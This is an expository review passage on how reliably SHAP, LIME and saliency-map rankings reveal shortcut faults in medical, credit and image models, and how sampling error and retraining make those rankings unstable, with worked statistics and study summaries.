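The most thorough investigation of this kind concerns images, where the features are pixels. Early in the pandemic, many teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, to help predict the diagnosis.

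The first sign of a fault was a drop in performance on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same two collections, but only 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Since guessing scores 0.5, the model had lost about half of its predictive power. The AUC of a model trained on the Spanish images fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70, when it was tested on the original ones. Simpler models showed the same gap. It remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so it's unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

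The drop in accuracy did not show what caused it, so the researchers used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its attribution. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test these leads. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's score rose by 13.85 on the log-odds scale, which took the model's estimated probability from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's score fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the score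 sharply.

A good result on outside data would not have shown that the model was sound. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish collection, so a model that relied on position could keep some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease.

To fix this, they recommend collecting better data. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the network's design had a limited impact, whereas collecting better data had a very sizable one. Each hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images, so that an image's source no longer reveals its label.

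### Watching attributions after launch

A model that was sound at launch can develop a fault later because its inputs change. Lundberg and colleagues propose monitoring for this by applying SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction. Each feature then gets a negative value if it reduced the error and a positive value if it increased the error.

Suppose a model predicts how long an operation will take, and the average is 100 minutes. One operation in room 6 takes 125 minutes. Without knowing the room, the model would predict the average, and the squared error would be 25², or 625. With the room, it predicts 120 minutes, and the squared error is only 25. If the room is the only feature, its attribution is −600. Now suppose someone swaps the room labels, so the model predicts 80 minutes for the same operation. The squared error becomes 2,025, and the room's attribution changes to +1,400.

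Lundberg and colleagues tried this on 147,000 procedures from two hospitals. They trained a model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error didn't reveal the swap, because these rooms handled only a small share of the procedures. But the plot for room 6 moved clearly from negative to positive when the swap began.

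The plots also exposed two problems that nobody had planted. The error due to the general anaesthesia feature rose briefly near the start of the simulated deployment. The researchers traced this to one hospital, where a broken link in the records system had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. The second problem developed gradually. The feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, improved the predictions at first but made them worse by the end. New catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure much quicker, but the model still predicted the old durations.

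These results come from past data, and a live system would have more ways to fail. Like permutation importance, the method requires the true outcome, which a hospital has on the day of the operation. A lender still waiting for outcomes can track only the inputs and the ordinary attributions. These might reveal a field that has gone blank, but they could easily miss an error like a swap between two rooms that the hospital uses equally often.

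### Why cases cannot give a detection rate

Researchers publish the faults they find. If a model relies on a shortcut but its ranking looks normal, the team has no reason to suspect a fault. Teams also have little reason to write up a surprising feature that turned out to be harmless. The published cases therefore cannot show what share of faults a ranking catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

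Rankings also reveal some faults more easily than others. The two SHAP rankings from 2026 exposed features that nearly amounted to the diagnosis itself, which are hard to overlook at the top of a list. A shortcut spread over twenty weak features would be much harder to see. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers already suspected a shortcut when they made the maps.

Caruana (2017) raised the same problem about the pneumonia project. Even if the team had corrected the asthma pattern in the neural network, the rule learner might have missed other bad patterns. Researchers can measure how many faults a method misses only if they know where the faults are, so they usually plant the faults themselves.

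## How often does a ranking miss a fault?

Nobody has measured how often rankings miss faults in the models that hospitals and lenders use. In test models with planted faults, detection ranges from near-certain to almost none, depending heavily on whether the person reading the explanation already knows what to look for.

A planted-fault test usually has five steps:

1. Corrupt the training data in a known way, for example by pasting a hospital's name onto the X-rays of one group of patients.
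2. Train one model on the corrupted data and another on clean data.
3. Confirm that the first model relies on the planted feature and the second does not. Without this check, a clean-looking explanation might only mean that the model never learned the fault.
4. Explain predictions from both models. The planted feature should stand out for the faulty model but not for the clean one.
5. Show the explanations to people and ask whether they would use the model.

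Sarpong and Commey consider this design important because it lets researchers know which inputs the model relies on. An expert can say which inputs should matter, but not which ones the model used.

A fault can escape notice in three ways. The attribution may be wrong, crediting a feature with more or less influence than it has on the model. The attribution may be right, but for a case that doesn't reveal the fault. Or the attribution may show the fault, but the reader may overlook it or explain it away. A better attribution method helps only with the first problem. The second requires looking at different cases, and the third requires giving the reader a clearer idea of what to look for.

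### The first tests used image models

The two best-known tests, from 2020 and 2022, both used image-recognition networks of that period. In the first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and tried 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the attributions showed |
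|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | The background stood out |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as when its label was correct |
| Damaged network | Reset the weights to random values, starting with the top layer | One family of methods gave almost the same maps as before |
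| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things, such as digits | Maps often looked normal, although the order of the pixels was very different |

The background fault is the closest of the four to a shortcut in real data. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures without an animal, so it had clearly learned the fault. On a scale where 1 means identical, KernelSHAP's maps scored 0.78 for similarity to the expected map and LIME's scored 0.88. Both scored about 0.6 against a stricter expected map, with no weight on the animal.

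Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating was 4, 4 or 3 for the sound model and 2, 2 or 3 for the model with the background fault, depending on the attribution method. Most people noticed that the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

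Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. A loan officer can't look at an applicant and see that a predicted 12% default risk should have been 30%. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might use attributions differently in a task they know nothing about.

### Faults that nobody has described in advance

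In the background test, the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature to ordinary images switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

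A visible fault was fairly easy to confirm. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag. It was much harder to confirm that a model relied on the blurred background, and all four attribution methods did poorly at this.

The maps gave false alarms for clean models, which ignored the tag. When the researchers added the tag to hand X-rays and explained a clean model, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to the same tag-only map. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless someone also moves or removes the tag and reruns the model.

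To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's maps with the clean model's on hand X-rays without the tag. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. The scores are less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' maps did differ. But an engineer normally has no clean model for comparison. Even with one, an odd-looking map of a hand would not lead anyone to suspect a tag that isn't in the picture.

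The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. Participants saw attribution maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on an idea someone has named beforehand, such as "tag". The table gives the median recommendation, where 5 means "definitely".

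| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Attribution maps helped somewhat. People who saw them gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who had no explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating might well be put into use. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model.

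A warning matters so much because it tells people what to check. Someone who suspects the tag can choose an image that has one, explain the prediction for the class associated with it, and check one corner of the map. Without that suspicion, they have to notice one odd thing among everything the map highlights, in images that may not contain the tag. The COVID-19 researchers had the easier task because they already suspected a shortcut.

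*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed this conclusion. It proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on faults unknown to the user, and concluded that some types may work. More recent research tries to automate the search for faults so that it doesn't depend on a person noticing them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a whole dataset, and tests statistically whether the ranks differ between models.

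*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports detection rates for models that take both an image and a text. Its method measures how credit for a model's output is normally split between the two and flags cases that depart from the pattern. A planted marker in the image raised the image's average share of the credit from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every case with an image marker and 73.8% of the cases with a planted line of text naming the site, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text cases but also flagged 4.4% of clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other.

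These rates are encouraging, but the test was very small, with at most 15 inputs in each group. The researchers also included only cases where they had verified that the model followed the shortcut. Because the method detects departures from a reference population, it would probably miss a shortcut that affected most of that population, as the recovery code did in the lender's data.

### When the attribution is wrong

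The most serious recent challenge to attribution maps concerns false alarms. In a well-known earlier case, the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network relied on it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that inference holds by training networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of the pictures of each animal had one, so the watermark gave no clue to the animal. In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

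The AUC of each model shows what it had learned:

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the confounded model lost much accuracy when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so only that model had learned the shortcut. If attributions reveal shortcuts, the watermark should have stood out for that model and not for the other two.

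The watermark stood out for all three kinds of model. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average area when the watermark was present, and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the model had trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for the models trained without watermarks.

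Some of these maps may still have been faithful. The AUC of the model that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced pictures, so the watermark did affect its predictions and deserved some credit. A model trained on balanced pictures may also use the watermark harmlessly, such as by subtracting it to reveal the animal underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A highlighted feature therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to associate it with the outcome.

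Clark and colleagues also reversed the way they stored colours, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the models were about as accurate, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. This is probably because many image methods multiply a pixel's effect by its value, or by its distance from a reference such as black. When bright pixels have values near zero, a bright watermark receives little importance, however much the model relies on it.

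In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The AUC of a model trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. Yet four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, regardless of which model was being explained. The researchers concluded that attributions depend more on a feature's salience, or how strongly it stands out in the picture, than on the information it carries. They used only one kind of network and left the methods on their default settings, so other combinations might do better.

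There is some evidence that attributions can track how much a model depends on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) raised the rate of a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% in steps and checked whether attributions to the real content fell as the model's dependence on the shortcut grew. Its own method, which scores concepts instead of pixels, followed the change closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. Tests run by a method's inventors tend to favor it, but a method is less likely to pass a graded test like this by chance than a single before-and-after comparison.

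SHAP and LIME can also assign importance to the wrong feature in tabular data. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic data in which one feature was pure noise. After training, they changed that feature so that it closely followed the model's output. Both methods tended to shift importance towards it, even though it had carried no useful information during training.

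The Shapley formula gives a feature exactly zero credit if changing the feature never changes the model's output and the analyst fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. The erroneous credit may therefore have come from a slight dependence on the feature that the model picked up by chance, from sampling error, or from the way the calculation filled in missing values.

### When the fault is not in the case

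An explanation of one case cannot highlight something the case doesn't contain. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, but not to the test pictures. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows.

They then explained one of these mistakes with Grad-CAM, a common method for image networks. The map mainly highlighted the sheep, but the cause was the missing square. Although the map may accurately show which pixels the network responded to, it would lead an engineer to look for something wrong with the sheep.

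Bacha and George found the fault by identifying the training pictures that had most influenced the mistaken prediction, then calculating which pixels gave those pictures their influence. The most influential pictures were of sheep with the red square, and the square stood out in the pixel calculation. The method requires access to the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished model may not have.

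Tabular data partly avoids this problem because every record has an entry in every column, even if that entry is blank. An attribution method can therefore assign importance to the absence of something, as it did to the blank recovery code in the lender's leak.

This protection disappears if the analyst uses the wrong reference population. Suppose the lender deploys the leaky model and computes SHAP values using live applicants as the reference. All of them have a blank recovery code, so swapping codes between applicants changes nothing, and the code's attribution is zero for everyone. The ranking would show late payments, utilisation and income at the top, as the analysts expected, even though the blank codes were pushing every applicant's estimate far too low. Using past loans as the reference would reveal the fault immediately.

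### When the reader misses it

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted common data problems in tabular US census records and trained models on them to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored either a model explained with SHAP charts or an interpretable model with its own charts. The researchers asked them a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer.

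| Problem | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 |
| Twenty errors too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The last two problems were largely matters of general knowledge. The first four were faults in the features, and the data scientists noticed them 11 times out of 44 (25%), even though the questions pointed them to the right features. The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the artificial spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

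In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names in the explanations shown to about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the other participants did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for deployment.

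Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the global ranking. Respondents with more experience were more reluctant to deploy the model, as were those who read the charts more accurately. People who used the readable model read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP.

A newer experiment tested how much it matters to a reader whether an explanation is correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak or a valley on each line determined its class, but it was hidden among similar bumps. A coloured band marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. The band covered all of the right part for some people, and 85%, 70% or 55% of it for others. After 20 practice rounds, everyone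 tried to predict the AI's answer for 20 new lines. Guessing would score 50%.

| Overlap with the right part | Average accuracy | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was already close to guessing at 70% overlap and hardly fell further at 55%. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

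The last column matters most for finding faults, because people can object to a rule only if they know what it is. Even with perfect explanations, nearly three-quarters of participants could not state the rule, including 11 of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly. Baer and colleagues chose an abstract task so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A credit analyst who sees named features is much more likely to work out the rule, but also has more opportunity to invent a plausible reason for a faulty one.

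### How far the image results apply to health and credit data

The findings about readers apply most directly to healthcare and finance, since Kaur and colleagues used tabular data, boosted trees and SHAP, as many lenders and hospital researchers do. But their participants were data scientists, not clinicians or loan officers. Sarpong and Commey note that tests in which experts use explanations for their real work remain rare.

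The watermark results apply much less directly to tabular data. A column in a table has no edges or brightness to attract attention, and TreeSHAP does not multiply a feature's effect by its raw value. If a lender recorded the unused share of a credit limit instead of the used share and adjusted the model to match, the SHAP values would stay the same because the reference borrowers' figures would change in the same way.

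Other choices about how to record a feature do matter. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found, using census records, that the way analysts sort a number such as age into bands can shift both SHAP and LIME attributions. LIME's own measure of how well it fitted the model barely changed, so it did not reveal the shift.

A feature that everyone expects to be important can also hide a fault in boosted trees. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, found two such faults while predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Their data come from education, but they used boosted trees and explained them with TreeSHAP.

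One of the features was skill difficulty, measured by the share of other answers on that skill that were correct. Leaving each answer out of its own average was meant to prevent a leak, but it created a worse one. Suppose students gave 100 answers on a skill and 70 were correct. Leaving out a correct answer gives 69 out of 99, or 0.697, while leaving out a wrong one gives 70 out of 99, or 0.707. A tree that splits between these two values can tell which answers in the training data were correct, but this fails on new students. The AUC on test data fell from about 0.77 to 0.63, and skill difficulty rose to 36% of the total SHAP importance.

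A teacher would expect difficulty to rank high, so one who saw only the ranking might not have objected. Padi and colleagues caught the fault with a separate test. They removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model, and checked whether accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of features at random. The model failed this test until they corrected the feature.

The second fault came from duplicate rows, which allowed a student's recent accuracy to include the answer the model was predicting. Padi and colleagues found it without a ranking, by measuring how well each feature predicted the outcome on its own. Recent accuracy had an AUC of 0.965 on the duplicate rows and 0.674 on the originals.

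## Does repeating the calculation give the same ranking?

Rankings from KernelSHAP and LIME can change even when the model, the case and the prediction stay the same, because both methods estimate attributions from random samples. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error, and statistical tests can show how much of a ranking is likely to stay the same if the calculation is repeated.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a German dataset of loan applicants. A neural network gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One KernelSHAP run ranked the loan amount, existing credits and the length of the loan highest. Another run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. Over five runs, no feature reached the top three more than three times, and existing credits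 ranged from second place to eleventh out of 16. This was an unusually bad case, since for the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Which methods have this error

KernelSHAP randomly samples both the sets of features to try and the reference records that supply values for the missing features. LIME makes its altered copies at random. A different draw gives slightly different attributions, which can swap the ranks of two features with similar attributions.

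Exact TreeSHAP does not sample sets of features, so it gives the same ranking every time for a fixed forest, as Man and Chan point out in *The best way to select features?* (2020). Other methods can use every set when there are few features, since ten features make only 1,024 sets. But any method that fills in missing values from a random sample of records has some error from that sample.

Fixing the random seed makes a program draw the same sample every time, so it also produces identical rankings. This hides the sampling error without reducing it, because another seed might have given a different order.

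### How error reorders features

Suppose one feature's true attribution (the value that unlimited sampling would reach) is 0.30 and another's is 0.28. Each sample measures how much the output changes when the feature is added, and these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of n samples then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. If the program samples the two features separately, the difference between their averages has a standard error √2 times as large.

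With 100 samples each, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.071, more than three times the true gap of 0.02. The order is wrong whenever the estimated gap falls below zero, which is 0.28 standard errors below the true gap. If the estimates are normally distributed, this happens 39% of the time.

| Samples per feature | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 39% |
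| 1,000 | 0.022 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.2% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, so ranking two features reliably takes many more samples when their attributions are close than when they are far apart. With 100 samples per feature, a feature with a true attribution of 0.10 would rank above the 0.30 feature only 0.2% of the time.

Hospital data show a similar improvement with more sampling. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and ran SHAP 100 times with different reference records. Using 1,000 records instead of 100 cut the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature; in theory, the factor should be about ten. The global ranking also became steadier, although neighbouring features still changed places, especially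 in the middle of the list.

Hwang and colleagues found more instability in a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. For a neural network explained with 100 reference records, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, and the top three differed in 49%. With 1,600 records, the top three differed in 19%. KernelSHAP could try every set of the ten features, so most of this error probably came from the choice of reference records. In a much smaller diabetes dataset, using all 313 training records reduced the disagreement to about zero.

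For several models of the borrowers, repeating the calculation changed the feature rankings more for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

Yuan and colleagues note that computing time rises in proportion to the number of records. Explaining 9,000 borrowers once with 100 records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per borrower, so using 1,600 records would take about two and a half minutes per borrower.

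It is unclear whether SHAP or LIME is generally more stable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases and measured how far down the ranking the features stayed clearly separated. SHAP did better overall, and on two of the four datasets its attributions were practically identical in every run. But Man and Chan found LIME at least as stable as SHAP for the top few features. They used a different version of SHAP and different amounts of sampling, which may explain the disagreement.

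### Testing a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker use hypothesis tests to find which places in a ranking are too clear-cut to be due to sampling error. The test for first place starts from the hypothesis that at least one other feature has a true attribution at least as large as the top-ranked feature's. If the observed lead would be very unlikely under that hypothesis, they reject it and consider the top feature verified.

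The test has to account for the analyst picking the feature after seeing the results, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually high partly by luck. It therefore uses only outcomes in which this feature came first, and calculates how often its lead would be at least as large as the observed one. With two features, this doubles the usual one-sided p-value.

Suppose we estimate two features' attributions from 100 samples each and get 0.36 and 0.25. The lead of 0.11 is 1.56 standard errors. If the true attributions were equal, each feature would lead by at least that much 6% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 12%. The lead is not significant at the 5% level, even though it is more than five times the true lead.

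When there are more than two features, the top-ranked feature must pass the test against every feature below it. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) shows that testing it against only the second-ranked feature is not enough, because a feature further down may have such a noisy estimate that it could really be the largest. In one of the paper's examples, a test at the 5% level that compared only the top two features verified the wrong feature as the largest at least 34.4% of the time.

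An analyst can verify the order of the top features or only which features are in the top group. To verify the order, the analyst tests the first-ranked feature against every feature below it, then does the same for the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure. If three places pass at the 5% level, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. To verify only the group, the analyst fixes its size in advance and tests each feature inside it against each feature outside it.

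The set of top features is easier to verify than their order. Suppose the example has a third feature with an attribution of 0.10, and 100 samples happen to give exactly the true values. The test for first place has a p-value of 78%, so it cannot verify the order of the top two. But the tests comparing each of them with the third feature have p-values of 0.5% and 1.1%, which verifies the two as a set. That is enough for a reader who only needs to know the two main features.

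### Deciding when to stop

Sampling until a ranking passes an ordinary significance test inflates the error rate, because each test is another chance for a difference to appear significant by chance. Suppose two features have equal attributions. A single test at the 5% level wrongly ranks one above the other 5% of the time. A program that tests after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, does so about 19% of the time.

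Goldwasser and Hooker propose two methods that avoid this. One of them, SPRT-SHAP, combines KernelSHAP with a sequential probability ratio test. After each batch, the program calculates the ratio of how probable the data are if the leading feature really leads to how probable they are if it doesn't. It stops only when the ratio reaches a threshold high enough to allow for repeated checks. In their experiments with a 10% error limit, the threshold was 8.

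StableSHAP gives each feature its own samples. If it cannot separate two features, it uses the estimated gap between them to calculate how many samples each one needs:

n = (z / gap)² × (s₁² + s₂²)

Here z is 1.96 for a 5% error limit, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single samples. The features at 0.30 and 0.28 need (1.96/0.02)² × (0.25 + 0.25), or 4,802 samples each. The program then discards both features' old samples and draws new ones, so that a chance result in the old samples cannot affect the next test. With exactly 4,802 samples, the test would succeed only about half the time, because the new estimate of the gap is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore suggest adding a margin, such as 10%.

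Neither guarantee is fully rigorous. Wald's error limits apply to two hypotheses fixed in advance, whereas SPRT-SHAP takes the size of the lead from the data. StableSHAP's retests use new samples, but each retest adds another chance of error. Both methods also assume that the estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances. KernelSHAP estimates all the features' values from the same samples, so its errors can be correlated. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) offers a test that allows for correlation.

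In tests, the methods still stayed within their error limits on every case. Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five datasets and explained 30 cases from each, running every procedure 50 times per case. They treated the most common ranking as correct. With a 10% limit, StableSHAP's highest error rate on any case was 10%, while SPRT-SHAP made no errors.

Because of this caution, SPRT-SHAP often produced no conclusive result. Even with up to 50,000 samples, it could not reliably verify the order of the top five features in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and error limit. The reported error rates for both methods come only from cases where the method succeeded in at least 90% of runs, so they do not show how often a user would get a verified ranking.

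In ordinary SHAP runs, often only a small part of the ranking was reliable. For more than a quarter of applicants in the German credit data, the 5% test could not verify even the top feature when the SHAP software used its default number of samples. For the median applicant, the test verified only one place in the ranking.

StableSHAP began with 100 samples per feature and allowed up to 10,000. Each sample took 20 runs of the model, ten with the feature and ten without, so a feature that was hard to rank could require 200,000 runs. Features that were easy to rank needed far fewer. For one person in a census dataset, marital status ranked first so clearly that it needed only the initial 100 samples. If two features are still too close to separate at the sample limit, the program reports that it could not verify the ranking.

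### When the ranking holds but the numbers move

Sampling error sometimes changes a ranking only slightly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the study of age bands, explained a fixed random forest's predictions for 120 people several times. The median correlation between the rankings from two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order. With the study's 12 features, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.993, and swapping two separate pairs of features, each two places apart, gives 0.944.

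Replacing each person's age with the midpoint of a band also had little effect on the rankings. The median correlation between the new and original rankings never fell below 0.979, which is equivalent to three swaps between adjacent features. But the size of age's attribution changed a great deal, which the rankings alone would not show. With three equally wide bands, the typical change in age's SHAP value was 59 times the change from rerunning the method.

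Four of the six ways of grouping ages into bands changed LIME's attribution for age no more than rerunning LIME did, so someone comparing two LIME outputs could not have told whether the bands or chance caused the difference. The study used the same random draws for the original and banded ages but different draws for the reruns. This made the reruns look worse by comparison, so the result does not show that banding makes LIME's rankings steadier.

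These results are more reassuring than those from the borrowers' data, but they cover only one dataset, one altered feature and one type of model. The reruns also appear to have used the same 40 reference records each time, which would leave out the error from choosing those records. The study mostly reports medians, which can hide frequent changes. The top three features had a median overlap of 100% between runs, but the median would still be 100% if the top three changed in 49% of comparisons, as they did for the borrowers.

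### A ranking can be stable and wrong

More computation fixes sampling error. With enough samples and reference records, an analyst will get the same ranking every time unless two features are practically tied. But verifying a ranking shows only that more sampling would be unlikely to change it. If the analyst set up the calculation badly, every run will repeat the mistake.

A method that gives more stable rankings can be less accurate. Some analysts use a clustering method called k-means to summarise the reference data in a small number of representative records. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the borrowers' data, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full reference data in 89% of comparisons, compared with only 6% for a random sample of 100 records.

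The lender's leaky model is another example. If live applicants were the reference, every run would miss the recovery code, so a test could verify late payments as the top feature.

A verified ranking also applies only to the model that produced it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that sampling error in KernelSHAP made the order of 11% of feature pairs unstable, while differences between 20 trained networks made the order of 87% unstable.

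## Does retraining the model change the ranking?

Retraining often changes the ranking of collinear features, even when the new model is as accurate as the old one. These features are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. Features that matter much more than the rest usually keep their rank. Averaging attributions over many retrained models gives a more stable ranking, but that ranking may be wrong for the specific model a lender used to reject a borrower.

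### Why equally accurate models use different features

Debt-to-income ratio is a borrower's debt payments divided by income, so it carries much of the same information as income. Suppose a lender trains a boosted model, in which each small tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it. To choose the first split, the program checks how much each feature would reduce the error. If income and the ratio would reduce it almost equally, the choice depends on a trivial difference, such as which borrowers the program sampled for that tree.

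A feature that receives more credit in the early trees tends to extend its lead. One split on income captures only part of the relationship between income and default, so the remaining errors are still slightly more closely related to income than to the ratio, and later trees are more likely to choose income again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested this with five equally important simulated features that had correlations of 0.9. Credit increasingly concentrated on one feature as they added trees to a single model, but not when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions.

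A bigger model can make the ranking less reproducible. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time, a single model of about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, while an ordinary tuned model scored 0.958.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the same three researchers found that XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, produces identical rankings for every random seed if each tree uses all the rows and columns, because nothing in the training is then random. But a lender will eventually retrain on new data, which can change the rankings just as a new seed can. With the seed fixed, the researchers trained 50 models on different 80% samples of a breast cancer dataset, and 45 of its 435 pairs of features were still unstable.

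### Why no ranking can have all three properties

*The Attribution Impossibility* considers three properties that a user might want from a ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

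Suppose income has the larger attribution in one training run and the debt-to-income ratio has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking must put one of them above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Whichever feature is ranked higher, the order will contradict one model's attributions, so the ranking can't also be faithful to both models.

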